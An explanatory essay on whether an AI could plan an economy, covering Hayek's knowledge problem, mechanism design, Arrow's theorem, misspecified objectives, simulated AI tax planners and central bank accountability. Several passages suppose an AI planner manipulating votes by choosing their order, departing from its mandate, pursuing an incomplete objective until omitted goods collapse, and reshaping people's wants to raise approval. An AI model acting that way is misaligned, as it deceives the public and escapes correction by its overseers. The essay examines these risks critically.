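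People usually praise prices for carrying a lot of information in a single number, and economists have proved a version of this claim. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) restates the theorem that, under certain conditions, no other privacy-preserving way of reaching an efficient outcome that everyone would accept uses smaller messages than competitive prices do. The paper stresses that these conditions exclude pollution and other harms to outsiders, as well as industries with large fixed costs, such as railways. The theorem is also only about the size of messages, which matters a great deal to a ministry that reads paper reports but much less to an AI that can read a billion receipts.

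Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, replied in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He argues that AI could predict which car someone will buy, but not how that person weighs leisure against income, which is private and may change from day to day. Firms struggle to find out what their own employees know, and he sees no reason why an AI outside the firm would find it easier. His best point is that an AI that allocated resources would lose the data it had learned from. Sandbu wants AI to learn from the prices and quantities in millions of transactions, but those transactions would never take place if the AI allocated resources instead.

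An AI could avoid this problem for a while by relying on old prices, but they would become less useful with every new product or exhausted mine. It would need a continuing source of new prices.

The Cosmos Institute puts more weight on knowledge that people cannot express. In its example, a bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, and senses that something is wrong but could not list the cues. Someone might train an AI on recordings of such meetings, but would first have to decide what to record, and that choice would depend on human judgement about what matters. The manager also has her reputation at stake and has to live in the same town as the borrower.

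Lending is a risky example, because software has done well at it. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Liran Einav, Mark Jenkins and Jonathan Levin, 2013) studied an American car-loan company that introduced automated credit scoring, and estimated that scoring raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. Car loans are more alike than loans to local businesses, so the bank manager may still have an edge in harder cases. But a machine may be able to learn what she knows in another way, even if she cannot explain how she knows it. The institute concedes this about driving, which people also once described as a skill that nobody could write down.

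### Knowledge that comes from trying things

The critics' stronger argument is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections, after the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have revealed the demand, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) likewise concludes that better computation cannot replace the process by which competing firms make discoveries.

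Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, cite estimates that around 40 per cent of new consumer products fail and that only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think that markets, like planners, waste a great deal, but that markets have done better because losses quickly shut down the failures.

Real choices matter because people tend to overstate what they would pay for something when researchers ask them. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with actual payments across 28 studies and found that the typical hypothetical figure was about 35 per cent higher. An AI could correct for an average error like this, but it would need some real purchases to measure the error.

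AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, so they can probably do more than repeat patterns in old data. But a computer can check a proof without asking anybody what they want, whereas Sony could find out whether people wanted a Walkman only by selling it.

However, it doesn't follow from this argument that only a private entrepreneur can run the trial. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to how its search engine, Bing, displayed ad headlines. Managers considered it a low priority for more than six months, until an engineer tried it on some users. The change raised revenue by 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, according to *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) by Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke. A large, centrally managed organisation had discovered something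 that none of its staff knew. An AI manager could run thousands of such trials at once.

An AI could also run markets. Pirrong describes how, in much of the United States, a grid operator collects offers from power stations and bids from buyers for each location, for periods as short as five minutes. A program then works out which stations should run. The price at each location is a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more unit of power there. Pirrong compares the system with the planning that Lange proposed. Unlike in Lange's proposal, companies own most of the power stations, decide what to offer, and lose money if they build in the wrong place.

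The charity Feeding America shows that bidding can work without private owners or profit. It distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks. As Canice Prendergast recounts in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017), the charity used to offer loads to the food banks in turn, without knowing what each already had from local donors. In 2005, it gave them an artificial currency, with larger amounts for areas with more poor people, and let them bid for truckloads every day. A food bank with plenty of local vegetables could now save its currency for cereal or pasta. The charity still decided how much each area deserved, but it let the food banks choose their loads because they knew more about what they needed.

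Whether an AI that did this for a country would be planning is partly a matter of definition. Prices would guide production, so it would not be central planning in the Soviet sense. But there might be no private owners, and the AI would have a great deal of power because it would set everyone's budget. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the view that advances in computing make no difference to planning, and argue that the debate has evolved with the technology. The evidence from the food banks supports their view that there are more options than a single plan or an ordinary market.

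Large, risky investments are the hardest case. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a commentary from a Dutch pension investor, grants that AI can experiment, but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, an inventor turned down by one bank can go to another. If a single AI judges every proposal, an idea it wrongly rejects gets no money anywhere. The AI would probably have to set aside funds for ideas it disagrees with, or let independent groups choose. It would also have to let some of those groups fail, which is hard for a benevolent manager for the reasons Kornai gave.

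An AI could probably create much of the knowledge that planners lacked, but only if people kept the freedom to choose, refuse and back ideas the AI thought were bad. Suresh Naidu, an economist who thinks that better data and models have reopened the planning debate, argues in slides titled *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism* for a society that can "self-experiment transparently". Transparency matters because an AI that secretly ran trials on people's wages or heating would deserve little trust, even though it would learn a lot.

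An AI planner's success would be hard to judge from outside. Gmeiner and Harper propose a test based on the Turing test, which a computer passes if people cannot tell it from a human. They suggest that an AI can plan an economy if its results are indistinguishable from those of a market. But they admit that once the plan has replaced the market, no market is left for comparison. A country could partly solve this by leaving some regions or industries outside the plan.

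### A simulated contest

Since no country has tried AI planning, some researchers simulate it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two versions of a market in artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner received a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand and calculated how much each industry should produce, including the inputs other industries needed. In the basic market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. The improved market had steadier prices and larger emergency supplies. A separate program then scored each system's losses on eleven measures, such as shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights.

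The planner did better than both markets every time. Its average loss was 0.10 in the first ten economies, compared with 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the basic one. In five more economies, its average loss was 0.11, while the markets' averages were again 0.27 and 0.31. The planner also won when a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose, although it came close to losing in one case with tight production capacity.

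Fernández Salguero then explains why these results are weak evidence about real economies. About 40 per cent of the industries in a typical simulation had no firm, because the program assigned firms to industries at random, and no new firm could enter an empty one. The planner, however, could set production in every industry. It also used the table of which industries supply which others, which the firms did not use. The planner gave priority to essential goods, which the scoring program rewarded, and the markets had no such rule. The planner's score for rights violations was fixed at zero in advance, so the tests could not have found any. Most of the "new" economies in the second round were of the same types as in the first.

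The simulation assumes that no new firms enter an empty industry, which is close to the opposite of what defenders of markets have in mind. It also assumes a planner that cannot violate rights, which is not much like the Soviet one. The exercise is still useful because all of these assumptions are written down, so a critic can change them. An ordinary computer also solved a linear system for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second, which confirms that arithmetic of this kind is no longer much of an obstacle.

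### Limits on computation

Kantorovich's method works when a planner can make a little more or a little less of anything, but some projects, such as railways, must be built whole or not at all. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that the fixed costs of such projects make the full planning problem impossible to solve exactly before the data go out of date, if most computer scientists are right about which problems are hard. In practice, planners rarely need the exact answer. Grid operators face a similar all-or-nothing choice about whether to start each power station, and every day their software finds an answer that is provably close to the best.

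*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim. It translates Mises's theory of human action into formal logic and claims that no procedure can determine, from a description of any economy and a target, whether some feasible allocation of resources would meet the target, because the problem is undecidable. It leaves the proof for later work. Under the standard definition, given in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), a yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always stops and gives the right answer for every valid input.

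The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Once Komendarczyk and colleagues add production to their theory, there is a possible economy for each program and input that imitates the program running on that input. A procedure that could answer the planning question for every economy could therefore also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

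This would not prevent an AI from planning well. Engineers can still prove that a particular program will finish despite Turing's result, and a planner likewise has to deal with only one economy, not every possible one. If the plan covers ten years and a finite list of possible actions, a computer could in principle check them all. That would take far too long, but the planner could settle for a plan that is better than last year's. The result would not favour markets either, because a market simulated on a computer is also an algorithm and so could not answer the question for every economy. Komendarczyk and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for the older arguments of Mises and Hayek, which are a more serious problem for an AI planner.

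### Why people would mislead a planner

All of this assumes the AI receives honest information. Soviet managers hid spare capacity to avoid higher targets, and people would have similar reasons to mislead an AI. If it sends doctors where the need is greatest, every town has a reason to exaggerate its need. If it taxes farms on what they could produce, farmers have a reason to understate their capacity. The AI's good intentions do not remove these incentives, because a town may still want more doctors than its fair share.

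Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Suppose an AI has one spare generator, which is worth 80 to one town and 60 to another. It asks both towns what the generator is worth, gives it to the town that reports the higher figure, and charges that town the other town's figure. If both are honest, the town that values it at 80 gets it and pays 60. It would gain nothing by reporting 200, since it would still pay 60. If the other town reports 100, it gets the generator but pays 80 for something it values at 60. Each town does best by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

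The general version, known as a Groves mechanism, charges people according to the effect of their reports on everyone else. It works for decisions much more complicated than one generator, and an AI could calculate the charges quickly. But the towns could agree in advance that one of them will report zero, and share the savings. The AI also cannot simply hand the money back to the towns, because they would then have a new reason to adjust their reports. And the rule measures need by willingness to pay, so a rich town that offers 80 to light a ski slope might count as having a greater need than a poor town that can offer only 60 to run a clinic.

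Feeding America dealt with that last problem by giving more currency to areas with more poor people. An AI could do the same, but it would have to find out who is poor, and people would have a reason to mislead it about that instead. The ratchet effect would also return unless the AI could bind itself not to use this year's answers against people next year.

The AI could punish lies instead. Fernández Salguero's simulation tested this by having some people exaggerate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. An audit compared people's claims with an independent estimate and fined those it caught lying. It caught 91 per cent of the lies, and liars did worse on average than honest people. But in the simulation the estimate was always roughly right and nobody could tamper with it. An AI that already had such good estimates of everyone's needs would have little reason to ask people about them.

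An AI could also watch what people do instead of asking them. Behaviour is harder to fake than answers on a form, but people change it once they know that something depends on it. Colombia used a formula to score households and decide which were poor enough for welfare programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that a large cluster of households appeared just on the eligible side of the cut-off around the time the government released the formula to local officials. Supporters of accountability would want the formula released, but releasing it also showed people how to cheat.

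Instead of keeping its scoring rules secret, a planner could use rules that are harder to game. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight estimated how hard it is for people to change different habits, and designed scoring rules that rely less on habits that are easy to fake. In a field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones, these rules did better than ordinary ones when people knew how the scoring worked. A planner could publish such rules, but would have to ignore some information that it could have used if the rules were secret.

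## Who would decide what the AI aims at, and could it be written down?

Even if every town and factory reported truthfully, an AI manager would learn only what each policy would lead to. It would still need a way to tell which result was better.

In an imaginary country of two people, policy A would give them incomes of 10 and 90, and policy B would give them 30 and 50. If the goal is the highest total income, the AI should choose A, by 100 to 80. Economists often add up the logarithms of incomes instead. This treats a 10 per cent rise as equally valuable to everyone, so one more unit of income counts nine times as much for a person with 10 as for a person with 90. On that measure B is better, by 7.31 to 6.80. A third policy, C, would give each person 35. Its total is only 70 and its logarithms add up to 7.11, but it is the best policy if the goal is to make the poorest person as well off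 as possible. Even if the AI could forecast the results of all three policies perfectly, which one was best would still depend on the measure.

Better data would help a little, for instance by showing how much extra income affects people's health. But moving from A to B takes 40 from one person to give 20 to the other, and no data can show whether that is fair. The choice is political, because the two people have opposing interests and neither has special authority to settle it.

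### Arrow's theorem

The AI could instead ask people to rank the policies, then combine their rankings. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a few conditions that seem reasonable.

Suppose a country can afford a railway, new clinics or a tax cut, and its voters fall into three equal groups. The first group ranks the railway first, then the clinics, then the tax cut. The second group's order is clinics, tax cut, railway, and the third's is tax cut, railway, clinics. Two-thirds of voters prefer the railway to the clinics, two-thirds prefer the clinics to the tax cut, and two-thirds prefer the tax cut to the railway, so whichever option the country chooses, most voters would prefer another.

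An AI that chose the order of the votes could then choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote would win the second. If the first vote is between the railway and the clinics, the railway wins and then loses to the tax cut. If it is between the clinics and the tax cut, the clinics win and then lose to the railway. If it is between the tax cut and the railway, the tax cut wins and then loses to the clinics. Every vote would be honest, and the public record would show a majority for whichever option the AI had preferred.

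Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he set five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. It must produce a ranking that may contain ties but never goes in a circle. If everyone prefers one option to another, it must rank that option higher. It must not let any one person's preferences always prevail. It must rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

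One way to prove it is to start with a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles the collective ranking whatever everyone else wants, and show that a smaller group must be decisive too. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose the first two groups of voters are also decisive together. Both prefer the clinics to the tax cut, so the clinics must rank above the tax cut. If the railway also ranks above the tax cut, the first group has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers the railway to the tax cut. If it doesn't, the clinics must rank above the railway, and the second group has prevailed alone. Opinions about a third option aren't allowed to affect how two options rank, so whichever group prevailed would do so on the same pair whatever people thought of the other option. A further step extends this to every pair. Any decisive coalition of two or more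 people therefore contains a smaller one, and repeating the argument leaves a single decisive person, a dictator.

An AI manager could escape the theorem by using more information than rankings, such as how much each policy would help or harm each person. Arrow refused to do this because he thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records. Amartya Sen disagreed, and most people make such comparisons whenever they say that a poor family needs the money more. If a policy would transfer money from Peter to Paul, Paul favours it and Peter opposes it, whichever of them is richer. A rule that considered only who prefers what would therefore have to treat a transfer from rich to poor the same as one from poor to rich.

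An AI with good data on health, income and hardship could probably compare people's welfare better than any ministry. But it would need a common scale, and choosing between total income and logarithms means choosing a scale. This way around Arrow's theorem therefore works only if somebody has already settled the dispute about policies A and B.

Less varied preferences might also help. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no circles if an odd number of voters all judge the options along the same line, such as how much to spend on clinics, and each likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. The middle voter's ideal then beats every other option. Christian List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that discussion can bring people closer to this pattern. But a national budget involves many such lines at once, and it would be a separate worry if an AI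 narrowed the range of opinion to make its own task easier.

A very capable AI might also learn everyone's rankings first and then pick a rule that works for those rankings. But anyone who picks the rule after seeing the rankings can also pick the result. Arrow wanted a rule that would work for any rankings because a constitution has to be chosen before people vote.

### What a written objective leaves out

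A parliament that agreed on a goal would still have to write it down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this task to drafting a contract. Firms rarely write complete contracts, because they cannot foresee every circumstance and describing each one would cost too much. They often leave gaps on purpose and expect to renegotiate.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens if nobody renegotiates. In its model, people value several goods that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. If the AI settles on a final result, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level, because the AI would otherwise take more from it to increase a good in its objective.

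In their example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community equally, but the software maximizes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the higher an amount already is, the more raising it takes from the others. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the software shifts resources, all four reach 5 and the total peaks at 20, the best possible. But revenue and quality can still grow, so the software continues until they are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, although the sum the software maximizes has risen from 2 to 14.1.

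The early gains in this example are real, which makes the later losses easier to miss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the losses can be unlimited, whichever goods the objective mentions, if pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted good can fall far enough. Real economies are less extreme because people usually object long before losses go that far. But the proof assumes nothing about the AI's motives and applies however clever the AI is.

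The same effect occurred on a small scale in English hospitals. In the early 2000s, the government set targets for how long patients should wait for a first outpatient appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. The clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital told the parliamentary inquiry that produced the 2003 report *On Target?* that the hospital had met its target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result. Carol Propper and colleagues found in 2008 that the targets did cut waiting times in England compared with Scotland, which did not enforce targets in the same way. Parliament learned about the lost vision because a doctor knew about harm that the target did not measure and a committee was willing to listen.

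*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. A parliament can't hold an AI to a mandate if the AI may depart from it whenever it believes people would want it to. This is true even of a benevolent AI, which may seem immune to Goodhart's law because it would care about the patients and not the target. A precise objective is easy to check but leaves things out, while almost any decision could satisfy an objective broad enough to include everything, such as "promote the public good".

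Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The AI could keep everything that its objective does not mention at its current level, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of those things. Or people could revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the goods that matter most. In the example, they would start with revenue and quality and stop when all four goods reached 5. This works only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react between revisions, and leaves them able to revise the objective. A parliament that reviewed the mandate every five years would need an AI that could not do much damage in five years, which would mean giving up some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

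### Letting AI design the rules

Researchers have already let AI systems design economic rules, though only in simulations and small games. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set income tax rates for ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Both the planner and the workers learned by trial and error, so the workers could adapt to each new tax. Some learned to shift income between years to pay less tax.

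The researchers had the planner aim for either average well-being, with more weight on people with low incomes, or total output multiplied by a measure of equality. In a world with four workers, the planner beat economist Emmanuel Saez's leading tax formula by 8 per cent on the first goal and 12 per cent on the second. But the planner did not choose the goal, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on that choice. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the planner's tax rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept this.

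*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people voted on the rules. They played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. Players chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among them. The researchers trained software to imitate thousands of earlier players, including their votes, and trained an AI to design the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations.

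New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, and 60.8 per cent against a rule that paid players in proportion to the coins they put in. It won only 54.5 per cent against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, and had no clear lead over it when the starting amounts were most unequal. The AI's rule also rewarded people for the fraction they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. It won 63.3 per cent against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

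Another result helps to explain why the AI needed data on real people. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings, and its rule for unequal groups paid out mainly to the three poorer players. In the real games, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost, even though the rule favoured a majority. Overall, 57.2 per cent of players preferred the first AI's rule.

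### Later experiments

Some of the same researchers gave an AI a harder task in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). The AI handed out resources from a common pool that would run dry if players did not return enough. It aimed to maximise the total amount players took home, rather than win their votes. It produced about 150 per cent more than the best of three simple rules, and less inequality. The researchers then wrote a simple rule to imitate the AI, which shared resources equally when the pool was nearly full and otherwise favoured the players who gave back the most. In a final contest, players earned more under a retrained AI than under this rule, but they said the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play under it again.

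The comparison was slightly uneven because players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, whereas players under the AI learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the preference may therefore be for the explanation. That would matter if an AI managed the economy, because people might give up some extra income for rules they could understand.

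Three other successors use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but in all of them the researchers still supply the goal. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same model played both 100 workers with different jobs and opinions and the planner that set their taxes. The planner raised the chosen measure of welfare by 93 per cent over American federal tax rates, although a systematic search found taxes that raised it by 114 per cent. When simulated workers could elect the planner, two of the three workers in one small society kept putting each other in charge, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports greater equality without much loss of output. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) applies the approach to a standard type of macroeconomic model, in which a language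 model chooses a policy and then has to respond to the consequences.

### What a vote in a game shows about legitimacy

The players' votes in Democratic AI are good evidence that people can prefer a rule designed by an AI after trying it. They voted with money at stake and after playing under both rules, whereas voters in real elections have rarely tried both options. But each group's vote only set the odds of which rule it would use for four more rounds. Players earned at most £8, and a result they disliked had little effect on them after the experiment.

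They also could not propose a rule of their own, argue with one another or appoint anyone to oversee the referee. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, write that training an AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leaders who represent people. Koster and colleagues had already warned that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and had rejected "AI government" in which software makes policy without human intervention.

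Whether the losers of a vote accept the decision is also a better test of legitimacy than whether the winners do, because the winners have no reason to complain. In an experiment designed to measure this, described in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants voted on proposals such as raising the American federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then always saw a simulated decision go against them. They rated how much they trusted the decision and how willing they were to abide by it. An AI manager would need this kind of acceptance from people who lost a job or a subsidy because of its decisions, and the acceptance would have to last much longer than a survey.

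### Who could set and revise the goals

A legislature has the best claim to the final say, since voters can replace its members. Legislatures already write short mandates for central banks. But a mandate for a whole economy would need answers to questions that politicians often avoid, such as how much more a pound is worth to a poor family than to a rich one. Officials sometimes answer them instead. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to judging public projects, suggests a weighting that favours poor people more than a logarithmic one would. It would count a pound about 17 times as much for someone with an income of 10 as for someone with an income of 90. Few voters have heard of this number, and an AI manager would apply it to far more decisions than the Treasury does.

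A citizens' assembly, chosen by lottery from the public, could discuss such a number at length without worrying about re-election. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The assembly's authority came partly from that referendum, because nobody had elected its members or could dismiss them. It also had one fairly clear question to answer, whereas an economic mandate involves hundreds of linked questions.

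An AI could also learn people's goals by asking them or watching what they choose. This would let it consult millions of people about details that no assembly has time for. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 814 Americans on gathering public views about AI safety. In one process, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote a policy. In another, the participant debated with four AI agents that played invented characters. Such methods are cheap, but an invented character isn't affected by the policy and can't later complain that the AI misrepresented it. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know an AI is learning from their behaviour may change it to sway the result. People also don't always choose what they want for themselves. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may still buy cigarettes.

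Markets don't need a written goal. Producers learn what to make more of from what people buy, and people can change their minds every day. But the more money people have, the more their wishes count. Under policy A, the richer person has nine times as much influence over what the economy produces as the poorer one. A government could give poorer people more to spend, as Feeding America did for food banks in poor areas, but somebody would have to decide how much more. Individuals also can't buy cleaner air for a whole city in a market.

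These methods work better together. Prices could guide the supply of shoes and bread, surveys could reveal problems that a mandate leaves out, and an assembly could propose how to weigh the interests of rich and poor. The legislature would vote on the proposal and set a date when the goal would lapse unless a majority renewed it. Arrow's theorem would still apply, so a different procedure might have produced a different goal, and the losers would have reason to say so. But they would know who had made the choice and when they could next try to change it.

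### Could the AI change what people want?

All of these methods judge the AI by people's wishes, which they assume are fixed. But an AI that ran the economy would influence those wishes. Suppose it has to choose between trams and buses for a city. If it chooses trams, people move near the stops, get used to trams and come to prefer them. The same happens if it chooses buses. A vote ten years later would approve either choice, so citizens could not learn from it whether the AI had chosen well.

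For an AI that aims at satisfaction, changing people's wishes might be easier than meeting them. People in a region who stopped hearing about railways might stop asking for one. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people come to want less when they believe they cannot have more, and such people would tell a survey that they were content. The AI could cause this without intending to, because if it learned from approval ratings, it would repeat whatever had raised them. In the 2025 pool experiment, the AI's generous offers tended to come before players gave more back, which suggests that it had learned to coax them. This made the players better off, and it changed how they played a game rather than what they valued. But an AI whose goal was approval would learn by the same method.

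The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised a similar worry in *The Affluent Society* (1958), arguing that satisfying consumers matters less than it seems because advertising creates many of their wants. Hayek replied in 1961 that almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Parents, schools and governments all shape what people want, so it would be odd to forbid an AI any influence on those wants.

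However, Hayek's reply also depended on competition. He argued that no single producer determines what people want, because each is only one influence among many. An AI that managed the whole economy would have much more influence than any company, and its rivals might depend on it for money.

The AI could instead serve the wishes people had before it took over. It would then gain nothing by changing what people want, but it would also hold them to wishes they had since abandoned for good reasons. Someone who once saw no need for clinics may think differently after an illness. A better test might be whether people would approve of how their minds had changed if they knew what the AI had done. Citizens could apply that test only if they had sources of information that the AI did not control. The legislature would therefore have to prevent the AI from controlling the funding of news, schools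 and opinion polls, even if the AI could run them more cheaply.

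## How is an independent central bank made to answer for what it does?

A legislature that writes a central bank's mandate gives unelected officials one of the strongest powers over an economy, the power to set the interest rate. A higher rate slows price rises by discouraging people from borrowing and spending, but some people lose their jobs or homes as a result. Politicians usually make decisions with such serious consequences themselves. Central banks are therefore the longest-running example of how a democracy can let experts run part of the economy and still question and correct them.

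### Why politicians give up the interest rate

Politicians have reasons to keep interest rates too low. A boom just before an election helps them win, and low rates make it cheaper for the government to borrow. During the Second World War, the US Federal Reserve held rates down to help pay for the war. It didn't reach an agreement with the Treasury that it would no longer have to cap the government's borrowing costs until 1951, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*.

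In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a less obvious reason for independence, which applies even to a government that wants only the public good. The best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, traces the modern case for independence to this idea and to Robert Barro and David Gordon, who applied it to inflation in 1983 (*Central bank independence*, 2026).

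In a simple version of the argument, the government chooses inflation, π, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = (\pi - \pi^*)^2 + \lambda\,(y - y^* - k)^2$$

The starred letters stand for the inflation target and the normal level of output. The first term is the harm from missing the target. The second is the harm from producing too little, and λ is the weight that the government gives it. The government would like output to exceed its normal level by *k*, because taxes and other obstacles keep some people out of work even in normal times. Output, *y*, depends on whether inflation surprises people:

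$$y = y^* + a(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. If actual inflation is higher, firms' prices rise faster than their wage bills, and they hire more workers. The number *a* measures how strongly output responds. Substituting the second equation into the first, and finding the point at which a little more inflation would do as much harm as good, gives

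$$\pi - \pi^* = \lambda a\,[\,k - a(\pi - \pi^e)\,]$$

Suppose the target is 2 per cent, λ = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *k* = 4. If people trust the target and expect 2 per cent, the government's best choice is about 3.3 per cent, which lifts output 1.3 per cent above normal. But people who have seen this will expect 3.3 per cent next time, and the government's best choice is then about 3.8 per cent. This continues until inflation reaches 4 per cent. People then expect the inflation they get, so the last part of the formula disappears and inflation exceeds the target by λ*ak*, which is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 percentage points.

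Economists call this excess the inflation bias. Output is back at its normal level, so the country has gained nothing from the extra inflation. The government's loss is 12, but it would have been 8 if it could have committed to 2 per cent.

The government in this model does worse because it stays free to do whatever seems best at each moment, even though it is neither greedy nor badly informed. Soviet planners had a similar problem, since they could not credibly promise to leave a factory's target alone after learning how much the factory could produce.

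### A stricter banker or a penalty

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the model, this means a smaller λ. With λ = 0.1, inflation settles 0.4 points above the target instead of 2.

The drawback is that Rogoff's banker does less to protect output in a crisis. Suppose an oil crisis would cut output by 3 per cent. A banker with the government's λ of 0.5 lets inflation rise by 1 point, and output falls by only 2 per cent. Rogoff's banker lets inflation rise by less than 0.3 points, and output falls by 2.7 per cent. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than society does, but not about inflation alone.

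De Haan and Eijffinger (2016) point out in *The politics of central bank independence* that the banker also has to be both strict and independent. A strict banker who takes orders will deliver the government's inflation rate, and so will an independent banker with the government's preferences. In this model, then, an official who shared the public's aims perfectly would be no help.

Carl Walsh found a way around this in 1995. The government appoints a banker with ordinary preferences, but the contract imposes a penalty for every point of inflation. The right penalty is 2λ*ak*, or 4 here. When people expect 2 per cent inflation and get it, slightly more inflation would otherwise reduce the banker's loss at a rate of 4 per point, so the penalty exactly offsets the gain. Because the penalty per point is constant, the banker still responds to the oil crisis as the public would want, with 1 point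 more inflation and a 2 per cent fall in output.

Bennett McCallum objected in the same year that somebody has to enforce the contract. A government that would enjoy the extra output may not want to punish a banker for providing it. No large central bank pays its governor by Walsh's formula, but the threat of dismissal for missing a target could have a similar effect. New Zealand's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* came close to this by making the Governor responsible for meeting published policy targets.

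The evidence on inflation mostly favours independence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, without slower growth. Adam Posen replied that powerful groups' dislike of inflation might explain both the independence and the low inflation. Nagel, who has a professional interest in the answer, reports that most studies still find an effect after allowing for this, though often a smaller one.

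British prices rose by an average of 7.3 per cent a year between 1967 and 1997, and by 2.5 per cent a year after the Bank of England gained control of interest rates, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). But inflation had already fallen to between 2 and 3 per cent by the mid-1990s, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) still set rates.

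Some governments may delegate monetary policy for reasons unrelated to inflation. William Bernhard argued in 1998 that politicians choose an independent central bank when coalition partners or their own backbenchers could otherwise bring them down over monetary policy.

### Who chooses the goal

A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own target, and instrument independence if it chooses how to reach the target. In 2010, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a broad consensus that politicians should set the goals and leave central bankers free to pursue them. Voters who dislike the goals can vote the politicians out. In *Central Bank Independence*, Carolyn Wilkins (2026) accordingly defines independence as freedom to use lawful tools for a mandate that comes from the public, combined with "hard accountability".

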